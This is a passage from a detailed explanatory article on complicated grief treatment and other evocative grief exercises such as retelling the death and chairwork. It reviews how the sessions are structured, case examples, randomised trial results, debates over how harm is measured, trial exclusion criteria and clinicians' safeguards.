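- Session 4 brings the first imaginal revisiting, in which the client retells how they learned of the death.
- Session 5 adds situational revisiting. The client lists places, objects and activities they avoid, such as a dead husband's shower or a box of sympathy cards, rates how much grief each would bring, and practises one that is hard but manageable.
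- Session 6 adds written questions about memories. The early ones ask what the client loved about the person, and later ones ask about annoying habits and what the client doesn't miss.

Choosing a manageable task is harder than it sounds. In another training scenario, a bereaved mother agrees to sit with her baby's blanket for three minutes a day. Her distress reaches only 20 out of 100, so she decides nothing is happening and empties a whole box of baby clothes. Her distress rises to 90–100, and she writes that she can't do this anymore.

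In session 10, the client and therapist review progress. The client repeats the questionnaires from the start of treatment, and they decide together what still needs work. In one example from the training, a client's total score for troubling beliefs about the death has fallen from 67 to 38. She still strongly believes she should have shown the dead person more love, though less strongly than before.

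The closing sequence, sessions 11 to 16, varies from client to client and includes the imaginal conversation. The client closes their eyes and imagines being with the dead person shortly after the death. They say or ask whatever they like, then answer as the dead person. This lasts ten to fifteen minutes, and the client and therapist then discuss it for about ten more. The last few sessions also deal with the end of treatment and dates likely to be difficult, such as birthdays and the anniversary of the death.

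### One revisiting exercise from start to close

Before an imaginal revisiting, the therapist explains the exercise and asks the client to rate their distress from 0 to 100. The client closes their eyes, pictures the moment they learned of the death, and describes what happened from then on as though it were happening now. The therapist records the story so the client can listen to it at home.

For about ten minutes the therapist says little, except to ask for another rating every so often, tell the client they are doing well, or gently encourage them to go on. The Center for Prolonged Grief tells therapists not to offer comfort, suggestions or relief from the pain during the story. This must be hard when the client is sobbing, but the client is supposed to find out that they can tell the whole story.

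The client then opens their eyes and gives a new rating. The therapist asks what telling the story was like and whether the client noticed anything, and they talk for another ten minutes. The therapist then invites the client to set the story aside until the next day, using a calming image or an exercise that brings attention back to the room if needed. Finally, the client commits to doing something enjoyable later that day. The exercise takes about half an hour, and the client's goals come next so the session does not end with the death.

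At home the client listens to the recording every day, preferably in the morning, and notes their distress before, during and after. The therapist arranges a phone call with them for the first day. The client repeats the exercise in three to six sessions, always starting from the same point in the story. If distress stays high or the client stops listening, the therapist looks for the reason and may slow the pace.

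One of the early patients, Ms. A, needed most of this repetition. She was a 56-year-old laboratory technician whose husband had died of lung cancer two years before. Her distress reached 100 in each of her first three retellings, and again when she listened to the recordings at home. Her score on the Inventory of Complicated Grief, a 19-item questionnaire scored out of 76, stayed at 59 or 60. If she had stopped then, she would have gone through weeks of extreme distress for no measurable benefit.

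In a later session Ms. A said she regretted not having time to say goodbye at the funeral. Her therapist suggested that she imagine doing it now and take as long as she needed. She pictured herself opening the casket, told her husband she loved him, and apologised for not being at his bedside when he died. She felt great relief, and came to believe that he could forgive her and that she could forgive herself. After that, the retellings became easier.

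Later still, she described her husband in bed during his last days. His image began to fade and her distress rose sharply, so the therapist suggested that she imagine waiting in the hallway until she was ready to go back in. She went in and out several times, until all she could see was his hand on the covers. She squeezed it and said goodbye. Her grief score was 30 by session 12 and 27 after 18 sessions, just above the researchers' cut-off of 25.

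Another patient, Ms. B, whose son had died after a car accident, improved much faster. Her peak distress fell from 80 to 50 to 10 over three retellings. All four patients in the report improved, but Harkness and colleagues chose them as illustrations and did not claim that the treatment worked. Of the first 35 patients, three left because they could not tolerate the retelling. Two had a new therapist who had mixed feelings about the treatment, and the third had a husband who strongly opposed it.

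### Why the conversation comes so late

The Center's training groups the imaginal conversation with the questions about memories, which therapists use once the client has made some progress in accepting the death. The conversation probably comes late because it also depends on that progress. In the theory behind CGT, people carry a mental model of anyone they love. After a death this model becomes more active, so they half expect the person to reappear, and this hope gives them some respite but adds to their longing. Someone who has not accepted the death could use an imagined conversation to keep the hope alive. After retelling the story of the death several times, they are more likely to experience the conversation as talking to someone they know is dead.

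It also helps that by session 11 the client has practised rating their distress and putting a painful scene aside. By then, the therapist knows the story well, has met someone close to the client, and has seen how the client copes in the days after a hard session.

Ms. A's case suggests the order can be more flexible than this. Her apology at the casket came around the middle of her treatment, and the retellings became easier only afterwards. But her therapist had heard the story several times by then, and was responding to a regret Ms. A had raised herself. Ms. A also did not have to answer on her husband's behalf. No trial has compared an early conversation with a late one.

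### The trials of 2005 and 2014

The first randomised trial, published in 2005, compared CGT with interpersonal psychotherapy, an established treatment for depression focused on relationships and changes in roles. It assigned 95 people to 16 sessions of one or the other. Of those assigned to CGT, 51% responded, compared with 28% of those assigned to interpersonal psychotherapy.

Researchers often turn such a difference into a number needed to treat, the number of people who must receive the treatment for one more to respond than would have done with the alternative:

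number needed to treat = 1 ÷ (response rate with the treatment − response rate with the alternative)

The number needed to treat with complicated grief treatment (CGT) rather than interpersonal therapy for one additional person to respond was 4.3. Wellbery reported in *Tips from Other Journals* that CGT had the higher response rate whether or not people took antidepressants. Among those not taking them, 42% responded to CGT and 19% to interpersonal therapy, while among those taking them the rates were 59% and 40%. HealthDay reported that 12% of the CGT group dropped out, some because they found the treatment too difficult.

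The 2014 trial repeated the comparison with 151 older adults with an average age of 66. About 70% of those given CGT responded, compared with 32% of those given interpersonal therapy, and MDedge reported that these rates held six months later. By the end of treatment, 35.2% of the CGT group were still at least moderately ill, compared with 64.1% of the interpersonal therapy group, according to Medical Xpress (2014).

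CGT reduced depression no more than interpersonal therapy did, according to the Center for Prolonged Grief's *Publications* page. Both groups had regular sessions with a therapist. If CGT's therapists had simply been warmer or more enthusiastic, their patients' depression would probably have improved more too, so an advantage only in grief suggests that something in CGT acts on grief in particular. The trial can't show which part. Another limitation is that Shear's group ran all three trials of its own treatment, and developers tend to get better results than other teams do.

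### The 2016 trial

*Optimizing Treatment of Complicated Grief* (Shear, Reynolds and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of 395 adults in four American cities. Half had been bereaved for more than 2.3 years, and two thirds had major depression. Everyone received either the antidepressant citalopram or a placebo, along with supportive care from the prescribing clinician. Half of the participants also had CGT.

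| Group | Responded by week 20 | Suicidal thoughts at the start | Suicidal thoughts at week 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CGT and citalopram | 83.7% | 32.2% | 3.5% |
| CGT and placebo | 82.5% | 25.9% | 6.7% |
| Citalopram without CGT | 69.3% | 30.6% | 17.7% |
| Placebo without CGT | 54.8% | 32.2% | 19.0% |

The most direct test of CGT compares the two groups that took a placebo. Of those who also received CGT, 82.5% responded, against 54.8% of those who did not, which gives a number needed to treat of 3.6. Adding citalopram to CGT made almost no difference to grief but did reduce depression. About 74% of the people assigned to CGT completed all 16 sessions.

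Suicidal thoughts also became much rarer with CGT. At week 20, 6.7% of the people given CGT and a placebo had them, compared with 19.0% of those given a placebo alone. Part of this gap was there from the start, but the rate still fell by about 19 percentage points with CGT and 13 without it. Among people who took citalopram, it fell by about 29 points with CGT and 13 without it. The trial excluded people whose suicidal plans required hospital treatment, so these figures don't show that retelling a death is safe for them.

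Participants counted as responders if an evaluator who did not know which of them had received CGT rated their grief "much improved" or better. Someone who was severely ill at the start could meet this standard and still have painful, intrusive grief on most days.

### Why more than half improved on placebo

The researchers expected 20% of the group without CGT or citalopram to respond, but 54.8% did. In 2002, Harkness and colleagues had justified the pain of their treatment partly by citing a meta-analysis in which supportive grief programmes had an effect of only 0.15.

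People in this group received a fair amount of help, about ten visits totaling four or five hours over the whole trial. At the first visit, which lasted about 45 minutes, the prescribing clinician took a history and explained grief using the same model as CGT. Shorter visits followed weekly for a month, every two weeks for another month, and then monthly. The clinician listened, asked about grief and suicidal thoughts, and encouraged the person to return to ordinary activities. Under the trial's rules, the clinician could not give instructions for exposure (deliberately facing avoided memories or situations), teach techniques for managing emotion, or work on changing the person's thoughts.

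Shear and colleagues think this care may have been therapeutic in itself. They suggest that doctors could help patients by learning to recognise complicated grief, explaining it, and offering empathy and gentle encouragement. They think this support may be a helpful alternative where CGT is unavailable. If they are right, which is plausible, many people improve without doing any evocative exercise. But the trial had no untreated group, so it can't show how much of the 54.8% was due to the support.

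Some of these people would have improved with time anyway. People often join a trial when they feel worse than usual, so many will feel better a few months later regardless. The response rate rose from 37.9% at week 12 to 54.8% at week 20, when visits had become monthly. That rise could be natural recovery or a delayed benefit of going back to work and seeing friends. But natural recovery is unlikely to explain the whole figure, because most of these people had been grieving for years without getting better.

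Taking part in research may also have helped. Participants had detailed interviews with an evaluator every four weeks, dealt with friendly staff who knew about grief, and had reason to hope that their capsules contained a real drug. Shear and colleagues accept that this may have raised the response rates. Every group did far better than the researchers had predicted; the predicted response to CGT with placebo, for example, was 40%, less than half the actual rate. So something common to all four groups, whether the support, the interviews or a generous standard of improvement, probably raised all the results.

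Missing data add to the uncertainty. Only 48.5% of the placebo group completed the full course of capsules, and more than twice as many participants as expected missed assessments. The researchers adjusted for this statistically but acknowledge that no adjustment can fully correct for it.

I think the support probably helped, though less than readers might infer from the 54.8% figure. The trial is also a limited guide to help outside a clinic, because its clinicians had training and supervision, saw the same person for months, and could add a visit when someone reported suicidal thoughts.

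### Whether the retelling adds anything

CGT raised the response rate by 28 percentage points over placebo and supportive care. That increase came from the whole programme, which included goals, a session with a relative and many more hours with a therapist, as well as the evocative exercises. To find out what the exercises contribute, researchers have to give two groups the same therapy but omit the exercises for one group.

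Richard Bryant's team in Sydney tested the effect of retelling the death. *Treating Prolonged Grief Disorder* (Bryant, Kenny and colleagues, 2017) reports on 80 patients who each had ten two-hour group sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. The groups worked on guilt and hopelessness, wrote letters to the dead person, recalled good memories and planned for the future. Each patient also had four individual hours with a therapist. Half of the patients used these hours to relive the death, for 40 minutes at a time, and then discussed it. The other half talked about anything they wished. Independent raters checked a sample of the recordings and found reliving in every sampled session that was supposed to include it and in none of the others.

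Patients who relived the death had improved more six months after treatment, and they still had the advantage at two years. By then, 4 of the 23 patients the researchers reached in that group (17%) still had PGD, compared with 8 in the group without reliving. Bryant and colleagues give the second rate as 50%, but they also state that they followed up 18 people in that group, which would make it 44%. A simple recalculation with all 18 gives a P value of about 0.06 for the difference in diagnoses, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance.

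The analysis of grief scores used data from all 80 patients and found a significant advantage for reliving, with an effect size of 1.15. This figure is probably too high because it comes from the linear part of the statistical model, while the full results suggest that the other group caught up slightly after treatment ended. The researchers also lost touch with almost half of the patients by two years. They found no sign that those patients had been doing better or worse than the rest, but the sample was small.

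Even with these problems, this is the best evidence that an evocative exercise adds something to grief therapy, because the groups differed only in how they spent four hours. The exercise tested was reliving the death, and the comparison doesn't show whether speaking to the dead person helps. Patients in both groups wrote to the dead, so any benefit from the letters would have appeared in both.

The trial doesn't show that people need to relive the death to improve, either. Grief also fell substantially among the patients who did not relive it. Bryant and colleagues cite an internet trial in which exposure and behavioural activation, a method that gets people doing rewarding things again, both reduced grief more than a waiting list did. Exposure was better for depression three months later. Another online programme, which did not use exposure, taught self-care and stress management to people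 at risk of PGD and also did better than a waiting list. In one study covered by *Mindfulness-Based Interventions for Bereavement*, people who learned to tense and relax their muscles, an exercise unrelated to the death, had less severe grief than those on a waiting list (d = 0.47).

### Mindfulness and present-centred therapy

Two recent trials compared therapy that includes evocative work with a full course of a different treatment. In 2024 Bryant's team reported on 100 adults with prolonged grief disorder who had eleven 90-minute sessions of either grief-focused cognitive behavioural therapy or mindfulness-based therapy. Five of the grief-focused sessions involved recalling memories of the dead person. The mindfulness exercises taught people to notice and tolerate their distress.

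The grief-focused therapy and mindfulness groups did about equally well at the end of treatment, but six months later the grief-focused group was ahead (effect size 0.8, confidence interval 0.2 to 1.3). Bryant, quoted in Gilbert's *Which therapy works best to treat prolonged grief disorder?* (2024), attributes this to people tending to relapse after mindfulness but continuing to improve after grief-focused therapy. This fits the idea that avoidance prolongs grief, since someone may learn to tolerate distress and still avoid reminders such as the hospital or photographs. But the American Mindfulness Research Association points out that only 60% of each group took part in the six-month assessment.

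*Grief-Specific Cognitive Behavioral Therapy vs Present-Centered Therapy* (Rosner, Rau and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test, with 212 patients at four German clinics. The grief-specific therapy had patients face the worst moment of the loss, work on their beliefs about it and do things such as walk to the grave. Present-centred therapy offered a supportive relationship and help with everyday problems arising from the death, without focusing on exposure or on changing beliefs. *Feasibility of Present-Centered Therapy for Prolonged Grief Disorder* (Vogel, Comtesse and colleagues, 2021) describes it as structured and including homework.

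Patients in both groups improved greatly. In the year between joining the trial and follow-up, their PGD severity fell by d = 1.64 with grief-specific therapy and d = 1.38 with present-centred therapy. Grief-specific therapy was ahead by d = 0.31 after treatment and d = 0.28 at follow-up. Only the first difference was statistically significant, and the researchers had chosen the second as their main test, so the trial failed that test. Still, the two differences are nearly the same size, which suggests a small advantage that lasted. The grief-specific group also had less depression at follow-up. Slightly more people left grief-specific therapy early (23 compared with 17).

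A d of 0.28 means that about 61% of the grief-specific group ended up better off than the average patient in present-centred therapy. The difference could come from facing the worst moment, changing beliefs, the walk to the grave or some combination of these. Given Bryant's earlier trial, I would guess that facing the death explains a good part of it. But patients in Rosner's trial whose therapists never asked them to do this still had most of the same improvement.

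### How many people benefit

Bryant and colleagues cite a 2011 meta-analysis that found an effect size of 0.53 for treatments of complicated grief. This estimate is rough because it pools different therapies and control groups, and it predates the trials of 2014, 2016, 2024 and 2025.

De Lang, de Jong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Treating prolonged grief disorder with CBT for insomnia* that even the best treatments bring a worthwhile improvement in only about half of patients, and note that they can be emotionally taxing. According to figures from Bryant's team in *CBT More Effective Than Mindfulness for Prolonged Grief Symptoms Over Time* (Psychiatric News, 2024), 15% to 25% of patients decline grief-focused therapy, and 17% to 50% may not respond to it.

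Whether the therapy is given in groups or individually may matter less. In *Group Vs Individual Grief-Focused Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Older Adults* (2026), symptoms fell greatly over time in both formats. Supiano (2012) adapted CGT for groups of older adults and found a better response than in ordinary grief support groups, although only 26 of the 39 participants completed the programme.

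### The untested conversation

No trial appears to have tested the imaginal conversation on its own, or compared CGT with and without it. *Internet-Delivered Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy (iCBT) for Spanish-Speaking Adults* describes a trial of a treatment that borrowed the conversation from CGT. Both groups received the same exercises in different formats, so the comparison can't show what the conversation added.

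The 82.5% response rate is weak evidence for asking a grieving person to speak to the dead, because the people who responded had an imaginal conversation of perhaps fifteen minutes after weeks of retelling, planning and support. Shear writes that the developers have not identified how CGT works, but that patients often say revisiting the death, though painful, made the most difference.

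## Who may be harmed, and how well harm has been measured

Evocative exercises are meant to hurt for a while, so pain during one does not by itself count as harm. Ms. A, the widow whose distress was 100 out of 100 as she retold her husband's death, eventually got better. Whether distress becomes harm depends mostly on whether it fades over the following days and weeks, whether the person can still sleep and work, and whether their grief ends up worse than it would have been without the exercise.

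*Adverse effects of psychotherapy*, the protocol for a systematic review, defines several terms for harm. An unwanted event is anything bad that happens during or after treatment, whatever its cause. It is a side effect if properly conducted treatment caused it, and a malpractice reaction if badly conducted treatment did. Deterioration is a meaningful worsening by the end of treatment, which the treatment may or may not have caused. Suppose a widower speaks to an empty chair as if his wife were sitting in it, then cries all evening. That is probably a side effect, and it may be gone by morning. If he is drinking every night a month later, he has deteriorated, but their wedding anniversary may have contributed more than the exercise did.

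### The claim that 38% of clients got worse

For years, researchers and journalists repeated the claim that grief counselling made 38% of clients worse, and nearly half of those with normal grief. The figures came from Barry Fortner's 1999 doctoral dissertation. Robert Neimeyer summarised it in a journal article the next year, writing that grief counselling was "typically ineffective, and perhaps even deleterious" for people with normal grief. Relias Media's *Timeline* traces the spread of this pessimistic view from Neimeyer's article to *Newsweek* in June 2007.

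*Is Bereavement Counseling the Victim of a Statistic* (2012) describes Fortner's 38% as an estimate of how many treated people would have done better with no treatment, rather than a count of people who got worse. Fortner calculated it by applying a statistic called the treatment-induced deterioration effect to ten studies. Someone whose grief score fell by 10 points, but would have fallen by 15 without counselling, would be included in the 38% despite having improved.

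The statistic relied on how widely scores varied in the treated and control groups. If a treatment helps some people and harms others, the treated group's scores should spread out. But they can also spread out by chance, or because the treatment helps some people a lot and does nothing for the rest.

Larson and Hoyt (2007), in *What has become of grief counseling?*, concluded that the deterioration claim had no statistical or empirical basis. According to *Study* (2007), a University of Wisconsin–Madison news release about their article, Fortner had taken the statistic from another student's master's thesis, and neither work had been peer-reviewed. Larson and Hoyt asked the American Psychological Association to arrange a review, and the reviewers agreed that the analysis was "fatally flawed".

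Larson and Hoyt mainly objected that the statistic ignored sampling error. If two untreated groups of 20 people are drawn at random from the same population, then more than a third of the time the variance of one group's scores (the square of the standard deviation) will be at least one and a half times the other's. A method that attributes such chance differences to treatment can find harm in a treatment that does nothing.

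Fortner later told Larson that the dissertation's formula also had a typographical error that reversed the sign of a z score (the number of standard deviations a value lies from the average). On a bell curve, that reversal turns 38% into 62%. The typo explained why Larson and Hoyt had got nonsensical results when they tried the formula on sample data, but correcting it would not deal with the sampling error.

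Bonanno and Lilienfeld (2008), in *Let's Be Realistic*, accepted that researchers had relied on an unpublished analysis, but thought Larson and Hoyt had overreached in the other direction by writing that there was no evidence of harm to bereaved clients. For example, two studies of programmes that included social activities had an average effect of −0.35, meaning treated people ended up worse off than the control group. Bonanno and Lilienfeld also complained that Larson and Hoyt had not reported what flaws the reviewers found. Larson and Hoyt had favoured a published meta-analysis with an average effect of 0.43, which Hoyt had co-written, over two others with effects of 0.11 and 0.14. Larson responded to the low figures by saying that many studies recruited people who had not sought help, often two years or more after the death.

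I think Larson and Hoyt were right about the 38%, and nobody should cite it as a rate of harm. But that does not show that the true rate is low. The average effects don't show whether it is low either, since an average of 0.11 could mean that everyone gained slightly or that most people gained and a few were badly hurt. In *What have we learned from research on grief counselling?*, Larson and Hoyt (2010) were still answering Neimeyer and Henk Schut about how much counselling helps. That dispute concerned grief counselling in general, so we can learn very little from it about empty chairs or retelling a death.

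### How seldom trials record harm

A better estimate would require researchers to ask participants about harm, and many have not. *The recording of adverse events from psychological treatments in clinical trials* examined trials funded by Britain's National Institute for Health Research. None of the 14 completed trials of psychological treatments mentioned an adverse event in its final report, though some participants probably had one. Among unfinished trials, 17 of 30 protocols for psychological treatments mentioned adverse events, compared with all nine protocols that involved a drug. The more recently funded psychological trials mentioned them more often.

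Research on online treatment has the same gap. *Mind-body internet and mobile-based interventions for depression and anxiety in adults* pooled depression scores from 53 studies, but only 18 studies in the review reported on adverse events, and nine of those reported that none occurred. Where studies gave a rate, it ranged from 2% to 11%.

*Internet- and mobile-based anxiety and depression interventions for children and adolescents* found only one study that used a validated questionnaire on negative effects. In it, 39% of the treated group and 29% of the control group reported at least one negative effect, such as poor sleep or more anxiety. Suicidal thoughts were slightly more common in the control group (12% compared with 8%), and the one suicide attempt was also in that group. None of the differences in negative effects was statistically significant. The review does not concern grief,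 but this study shows why researchers need a control group to measure harm as well as benefit. Without one, a reader might have attributed the whole 39% to the therapy.

Ottingerová and colleagues reviewed 22 trials of chairwork but did not set out to extract data on harm. People who left a trial because an exercise upset them are also especially likely to have missing outcome data.

In *Working with the inner critic in patients with depression using chairwork*, Kroener, Mahler and Sosic-Vasic (2024) set out to measure safety. They gave seven patients three sessions each and tracked suicidal thinking with a questionnaire. No patients dropped out, and the researchers concluded that the technique was safe. Seven patients are far too few to support that conclusion. Even if the sessions seriously harmed one patient in three on average, a study of seven patients would have about a 6% chance of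 finding no serious harm.

The planned trial of emotion-focused therapy for PGD should be more informative. Gamoneda and colleagues will measure grief and general distress at every session in both the therapy and self-help groups. They will also report how many people reliably deteriorate, meaning that their grief worsens by more than measurement error is likely to explain. One weakness is that the principal investigator, who also trains and supervises the therapists, will document adverse events, and the team plans no independent audit.

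### Signs of harm in the studies so far

In the 2016 trial of CGT, therapists watched how people responded to retelling the death and facing reminders of it. Shear and colleagues report "no serious untoward responses". By a common rule of thumb, if an event happens to none of n people, its true rate is probably (with 95% confidence) below about 3 ÷ n. The trial assigned 195 people to CGT, so the rate of serious reactions would be below about 1.5%, or one in 65. The real limit is a little higher because some people left before finishing the exercises.

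This calculation is valid only if the therapists noticed every serious reaction. They were monitoring their own treatment, and they were less likely to hear from someone who had stopped coming. One participant died by suicide during the study, and the study team and the ethics board judged the death unrelated to the research. The trial's independent evaluators rated change on a scale from "very much improved" to "very much worse", but the main results give figures only for those who improved. A count of those who got worse in each of the four groups would be more informative about harm than the therapists' notes.

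In *Treatment of Complicated Grief in Survivors of Suicide Loss*, Zisook, Shear and colleagues (2018) used data from the same trial to check how well CGT was tolerated by people bereaved by suicide, who might seem the most likely to find the retelling unbearable. Of the 27 assigned to CGT, 74% completed all 16 sessions, compared with 77% of people bereaved by natural causes and 64% of those bereaved by accident or homicide. These differences could easily be due to chance. Among people bereaved by suicide, 82% of those assigned to CGT completed twelve weeks of capsules, compared with only 36% of those in the groups without CGT, where about a fifth dropped out in the first week.

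Among people bereaved by suicide, 64% responded to CGT, compared with 84% after a natural death and 93% after an accident or homicide. But their grief symptoms, avoidance and suicidal thoughts improved about as much as other people's. The samples were small, but there was no sign that retelling a suicide makes people drop out of treatment.

The clearest warning about the empty chair comes from Sandra Paivio's 2010 trial with survivors of childhood abuse. Of those who confronted their imagined abuser in the chair, 20% dropped out, compared with 7% in a gentler version without it. Ottingerová and colleagues call the difference significant and suggest that some clients find the confrontation too intense. But the percentages represent very few people. If the trial's 45 participants were those who finished, the figures fit 5 dropouts among 25 people and 2 among 27, and a gap that large would arise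 by chance about one time in four.

Dropping out is also an ambiguous sign. A client may leave because the exercise has made things worse, or because they sensed that it would and stopped in time. Those who stayed in the chair version had a somewhat higher rate of clinically significant change, and severe personality problems were associated with poorer results mainly in the gentler version. Another trial, with 95 patients who had post-traumatic stress disorder, tested a chair-based treatment in which patients put their beliefs about themselves through a mock trial. Of those patients, 13.6% dropped out, compared with 33.3% of those given prolonged exposure, in which patients repeatedly face the trauma. The part some people can't tolerate may be confronting an abuser, rather than talking to a chair.

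*Chairwork in schema therapy for patients with borderline personality disorder* (Josek, Schaich and colleagues, 2023) reports what 29 patients said about the exercise. Borderline personality disorder involves very unstable emotions and relationships, and often self-harm. These patients mostly used the chairs for conversations between parts of themselves, such as a punishing inner voice and a frightened child. Of the 29, 52% described emotional pain right after the exercise, and 31% described relief. Three felt that their therapist had pushed them too hard. One of them recalled saying "No, no more" and being told that there were still five minutes left.

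All 29 also reported lasting benefits, including calmer relationships and, for some, less self-harm. Most (83%) thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and one thought the opposite. So even in a group prone to overwhelming emotion, patients who felt pain right after an exercise often improved later. But the patients were volunteers, nearly all of whom had had at least six months of therapy, and people who disliked the therapy may not have volunteered.

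A companion study interviewed slightly fewer of the same patients about imagery rescripting, in which they revisited a childhood memory and changed what happened. More than 80% reported overwhelming emotions, and 19% thought the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. Revisiting a traumatic memory seems to have been harder on these patients than a dialogue in the present.

### People the trials turned away

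The trials that produced these results excluded some people. The exclusion criteria listed below come from the 2016 CGT trial and from Gamoneda and colleagues' protocol.

| Reason | CGT trial (2016) | Emotion-focused therapy protocol (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis | Any psychotic disorder, past or present | Psychosis |
| Bipolar disorder | Bipolar I disorder | Not listed |
| Alcohol or drugs | Substance use disorder in the past six months | Substance abuse |
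| Suicide risk | Active plans that require hospital care | Any report of having made plans |
| Violence | Not listed | Any report of physical violence towards others |
| Cognitive impairment | Below 21 out of 30 on a screening test | Organic brain syndrome |
| Eating disorder | Not listed | Excluded |
| Recent death | Not listed | Less than six months ago |
| Other treatment | Current psychotherapy or antidepressants | Current psychological treatment |
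| Legal claims | Lawsuit or disability claim over the death | Not listed |

Excluding a group from a trial leaves the treatment untested in that group, but isn't evidence that the treatment harms them. Researchers probably exclude people involved in lawsuits because a claim for damages could affect how ill they say they are, not because a lawsuit makes it dangerous to retell a death. They exclude people in other therapy because they couldn't tell which treatment had worked. Safety is a more likely reason for excluding people with psychosis or suicidal plans, along with the need to get them more urgent help. Gamoneda and colleagues will refer everyone they exclude to a suitable service.

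The two lists also differ in ways that no evidence of harm seems to explain. The newer protocol excludes anyone who reports having made a suicide plan, while the older trial excluded only those whose plans required hospital care. More than half of the participants in the older trial had wished to be dead at some point since their loss, so such a wish did not exclude people from CGT. The six-month rule is a smaller difference than it appears, because nobody in the older trial had been bereaved for less than about half a year. The German trial from which Josek and colleagues recruited used different criteria from both. It accepted people with substance problems unless they were severe enough to need detoxification, and about a quarter of the patients interviewed had such a disorder.

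These trials therefore provide no estimate of benefit or risk for someone with bipolar I disorder, or for someone whose father died last week. A therapist who uses an evocative technique with either person has to rely on clinical judgement.

### What therapists advise, and why

Much of that judgement appears in *Techniques of Grief Therapy*, a handbook that Neimeyer edited. He warns against chair work for people with intense traumatic distress, people who cannot suspend disbelief, and people whose religion rules out symbolic conversation with the dead. The handbook also advises therapists to use imagined conversations very cautiously, if at all, with clients who are suicidal, traumatised, psychotic or prone to dissociation. These warnings rest on clinical experience, and the ways harm might occur are plausible but largely untested.

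The most common caution concerns trauma. A woman who found her brother's body may try to picture him in the chair but see the body instead, and feel the original terror again. If she stops at that moment, she may learn only that thinking about him is unbearable. CGT and Richard Bryant's therapy also take people back to the death, but they do so deliberately and with good results. They prepare the client for the scene and return to it until it becomes easier to bear. In a dialogue about an old quarrel, however, the same scene may surprise both client and therapist.

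A person with psychosis may lose track of the pretence. A man who believes that his dead father sends him messages could hear the imagined reply as another message, and could take a reproach as an order. Sensing or hearing the dead is not in itself psychosis, as the dreams and visions of Cambodian mourners show. Ottingerová and colleagues say that chairwork is effective for psychosis, but the publication they cite for this is one they excluded from their own review as a descriptive or theoretical overview without original data.

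People who can't suspend disbelief, or who have trouble picturing a face, probably risk less. They may feel foolish or think they have failed at grieving. In Josek and colleagues' study, one patient said, "I don't want to talk to chairs," and 11 of the 29 patients felt embarrassed or ashamed during chairwork.

People who dissociate feel unreal or cut off from their surroundings, and may lose track of where they are. An exercise in which a client speaks as their dead mother and then returns to their own seat requires a similar but controlled shift, and someone who dissociates may not come back from it easily. They may also go numb and look calm, so the therapist carries on. Kosminsky and McDevitt (2012), in *Eye movement desensitization and reprocessing (EMDR)*, advise that only clinicians trained to work with dissociation should use EMDR with such clients. In EMDR, the client holds a painful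 memory in mind while following a moving object or another rhythmic stimulus. Kosminsky and McDevitt also advise that clients with substance problems have support in place beforehand, and that those with heart conditions, seizures or a past stroke see their doctor first.

For a suicidal person, a vivid imagined conversation with the one who died could strengthen the wish to be with them, or produce a reply that confirms the person's guilt. Suicidal thoughts became less common in the CGT trial, but clinicians asked about them throughout. In the first weeks of grief, strong feeling may overwhelm clients before they know the therapist well enough to rely on that support, and much of their pain is likely to ease without any exercise. The handbook suggests that such clients may need to wait.

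Therapists can easily miss religious objections, because a client may go along with the exercise out of politeness. A client who believes that God forbids calling on the dead could leave feeling that they have sinned, cancel the next appointment, and never tell the therapist why.

The handbook's advice on guided imagery also cautions about unhealthy emotional dependence on the relationship with the dead person. A widow who already spends every evening talking to her husband's photograph might take to the exercise at once. She would probably cry, feel close to him and ask to do it again. The session would seem a success, but the harm would show in her life outside it, where she no longer sees her friends.

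The handbook has no chapter on psychodrama, but the same cautions presumably apply. Working in a group adds a further risk, because the people watching have had losses too, and a hospital scene staged for one member may closely resemble what another recently went through. The director has to notice whether that person is distressed while also running the scene.

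## Clinicians' training and safeguards, and treatment with fewer of them

A warning about psychosis or suicide protects people only if someone asks them about both before the exercise begins. Therapists take several precautions of this kind around evocative exercises, and those below come from complicated grief treatment (CGT), emotion-focused therapy and online grief therapy.

| Step | What the clinician does | What it guards against |
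| --- | --- | --- |
| Assessment | Asks about the death, other disorders, alcohol and suicidal thoughts | Using the exercise with someone who needs different or more urgent help |
| Explanation | Describes the exercise and the reason for it | Surprise, and pain that seems to have no purpose |
| Consent | Leaves the decision to the client | Pressure, and objections the client hasn't voiced |
| Working relationship | Gets to know the client before the hardest work | Clients who hide distress or agree out of politeness |
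| Distress ratings | Asks for a number before, during and after | Missing the distress of someone who looks calm |
| Slowing or stopping | Pauses, picks an easier task or drops the exercise | Distress the client cannot manage |
| Planned close | Helps the client put the scene aside and plan something pleasant | Sending the client home at the worst moment of the story |
| Contact between sessions | Phones or writes | Deterioration at home that nobody notices |
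| Referral | Finds a more suitable service | Leaving the client with no help at all |

### Before, during and after the exercise

In the CGT manual, Shear tells therapists to complete a full assessment and treat any more pressing problem first. As a rule of thumb, they wait until at least six months after the death, and they consider whether the person's grief is already easing. Some people who worry that they are grieving too hard or for too long may need no treatment once a clinician reminds them that pain after an important loss is universal.

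The Swedish internet study illustrates what an assessment can find. Berglund and colleagues turned away 12 of the 26 people who applied to their grief programme. Three had another main problem, such as post-traumatic stress disorder, and two were in a crisis unrelated to the death. Two were at high risk of suicide or already in specialist psychiatric care, and one had symptoms too mild to need treatment. So at least eight of the 26 applicants seemed to need a different treatment or none. Nobody tested whether the psychologists judged these cases correctly, but a programme that accepted everyone would have given all eight the same exercises as the other applicants.

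Consent involves more than signing a form. Shear writes that the choice is always the patient's, but also that therapists should recommend the exercises with confidence, so that patients feel safe enough to take some risks. A client who says "I'd rather not" may be avoiding what treatment is meant to help them face, or may simply be refusing. A therapist who has known the client for some weeks has a better chance of telling which it is, but having a therapist did not keep the patient in the chairwork study from reaching the point of saying "No, no more."

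Therapists expect high distress ratings during the early retellings in CGT, so a high rating alone isn't a reason to stop. Stopping at the peak can confirm a client's fear of the memory, so therapists usually try to bring the distress down first. Shear does advise suspending the treatment if a new problem emerges, such as a psychiatric emergency or a crisis in the client's life, until the therapist has dealt with it.

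Researchers often set a threshold in advance for stepping in after a session. The Swedish participants answered a question about suicidal thoughts every week, and a psychologist phoned anyone who scored four or more. If necessary, the psychologist drew up a safety plan with the person or referred them to the emergency psychiatric unit. In their planned trial of emotion-focused therapy, Gamoneda and colleagues will also check whether people referred elsewhere got help. This matters because someone given only a phone number may find that the service has a full waiting list.

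### How much training therapists have

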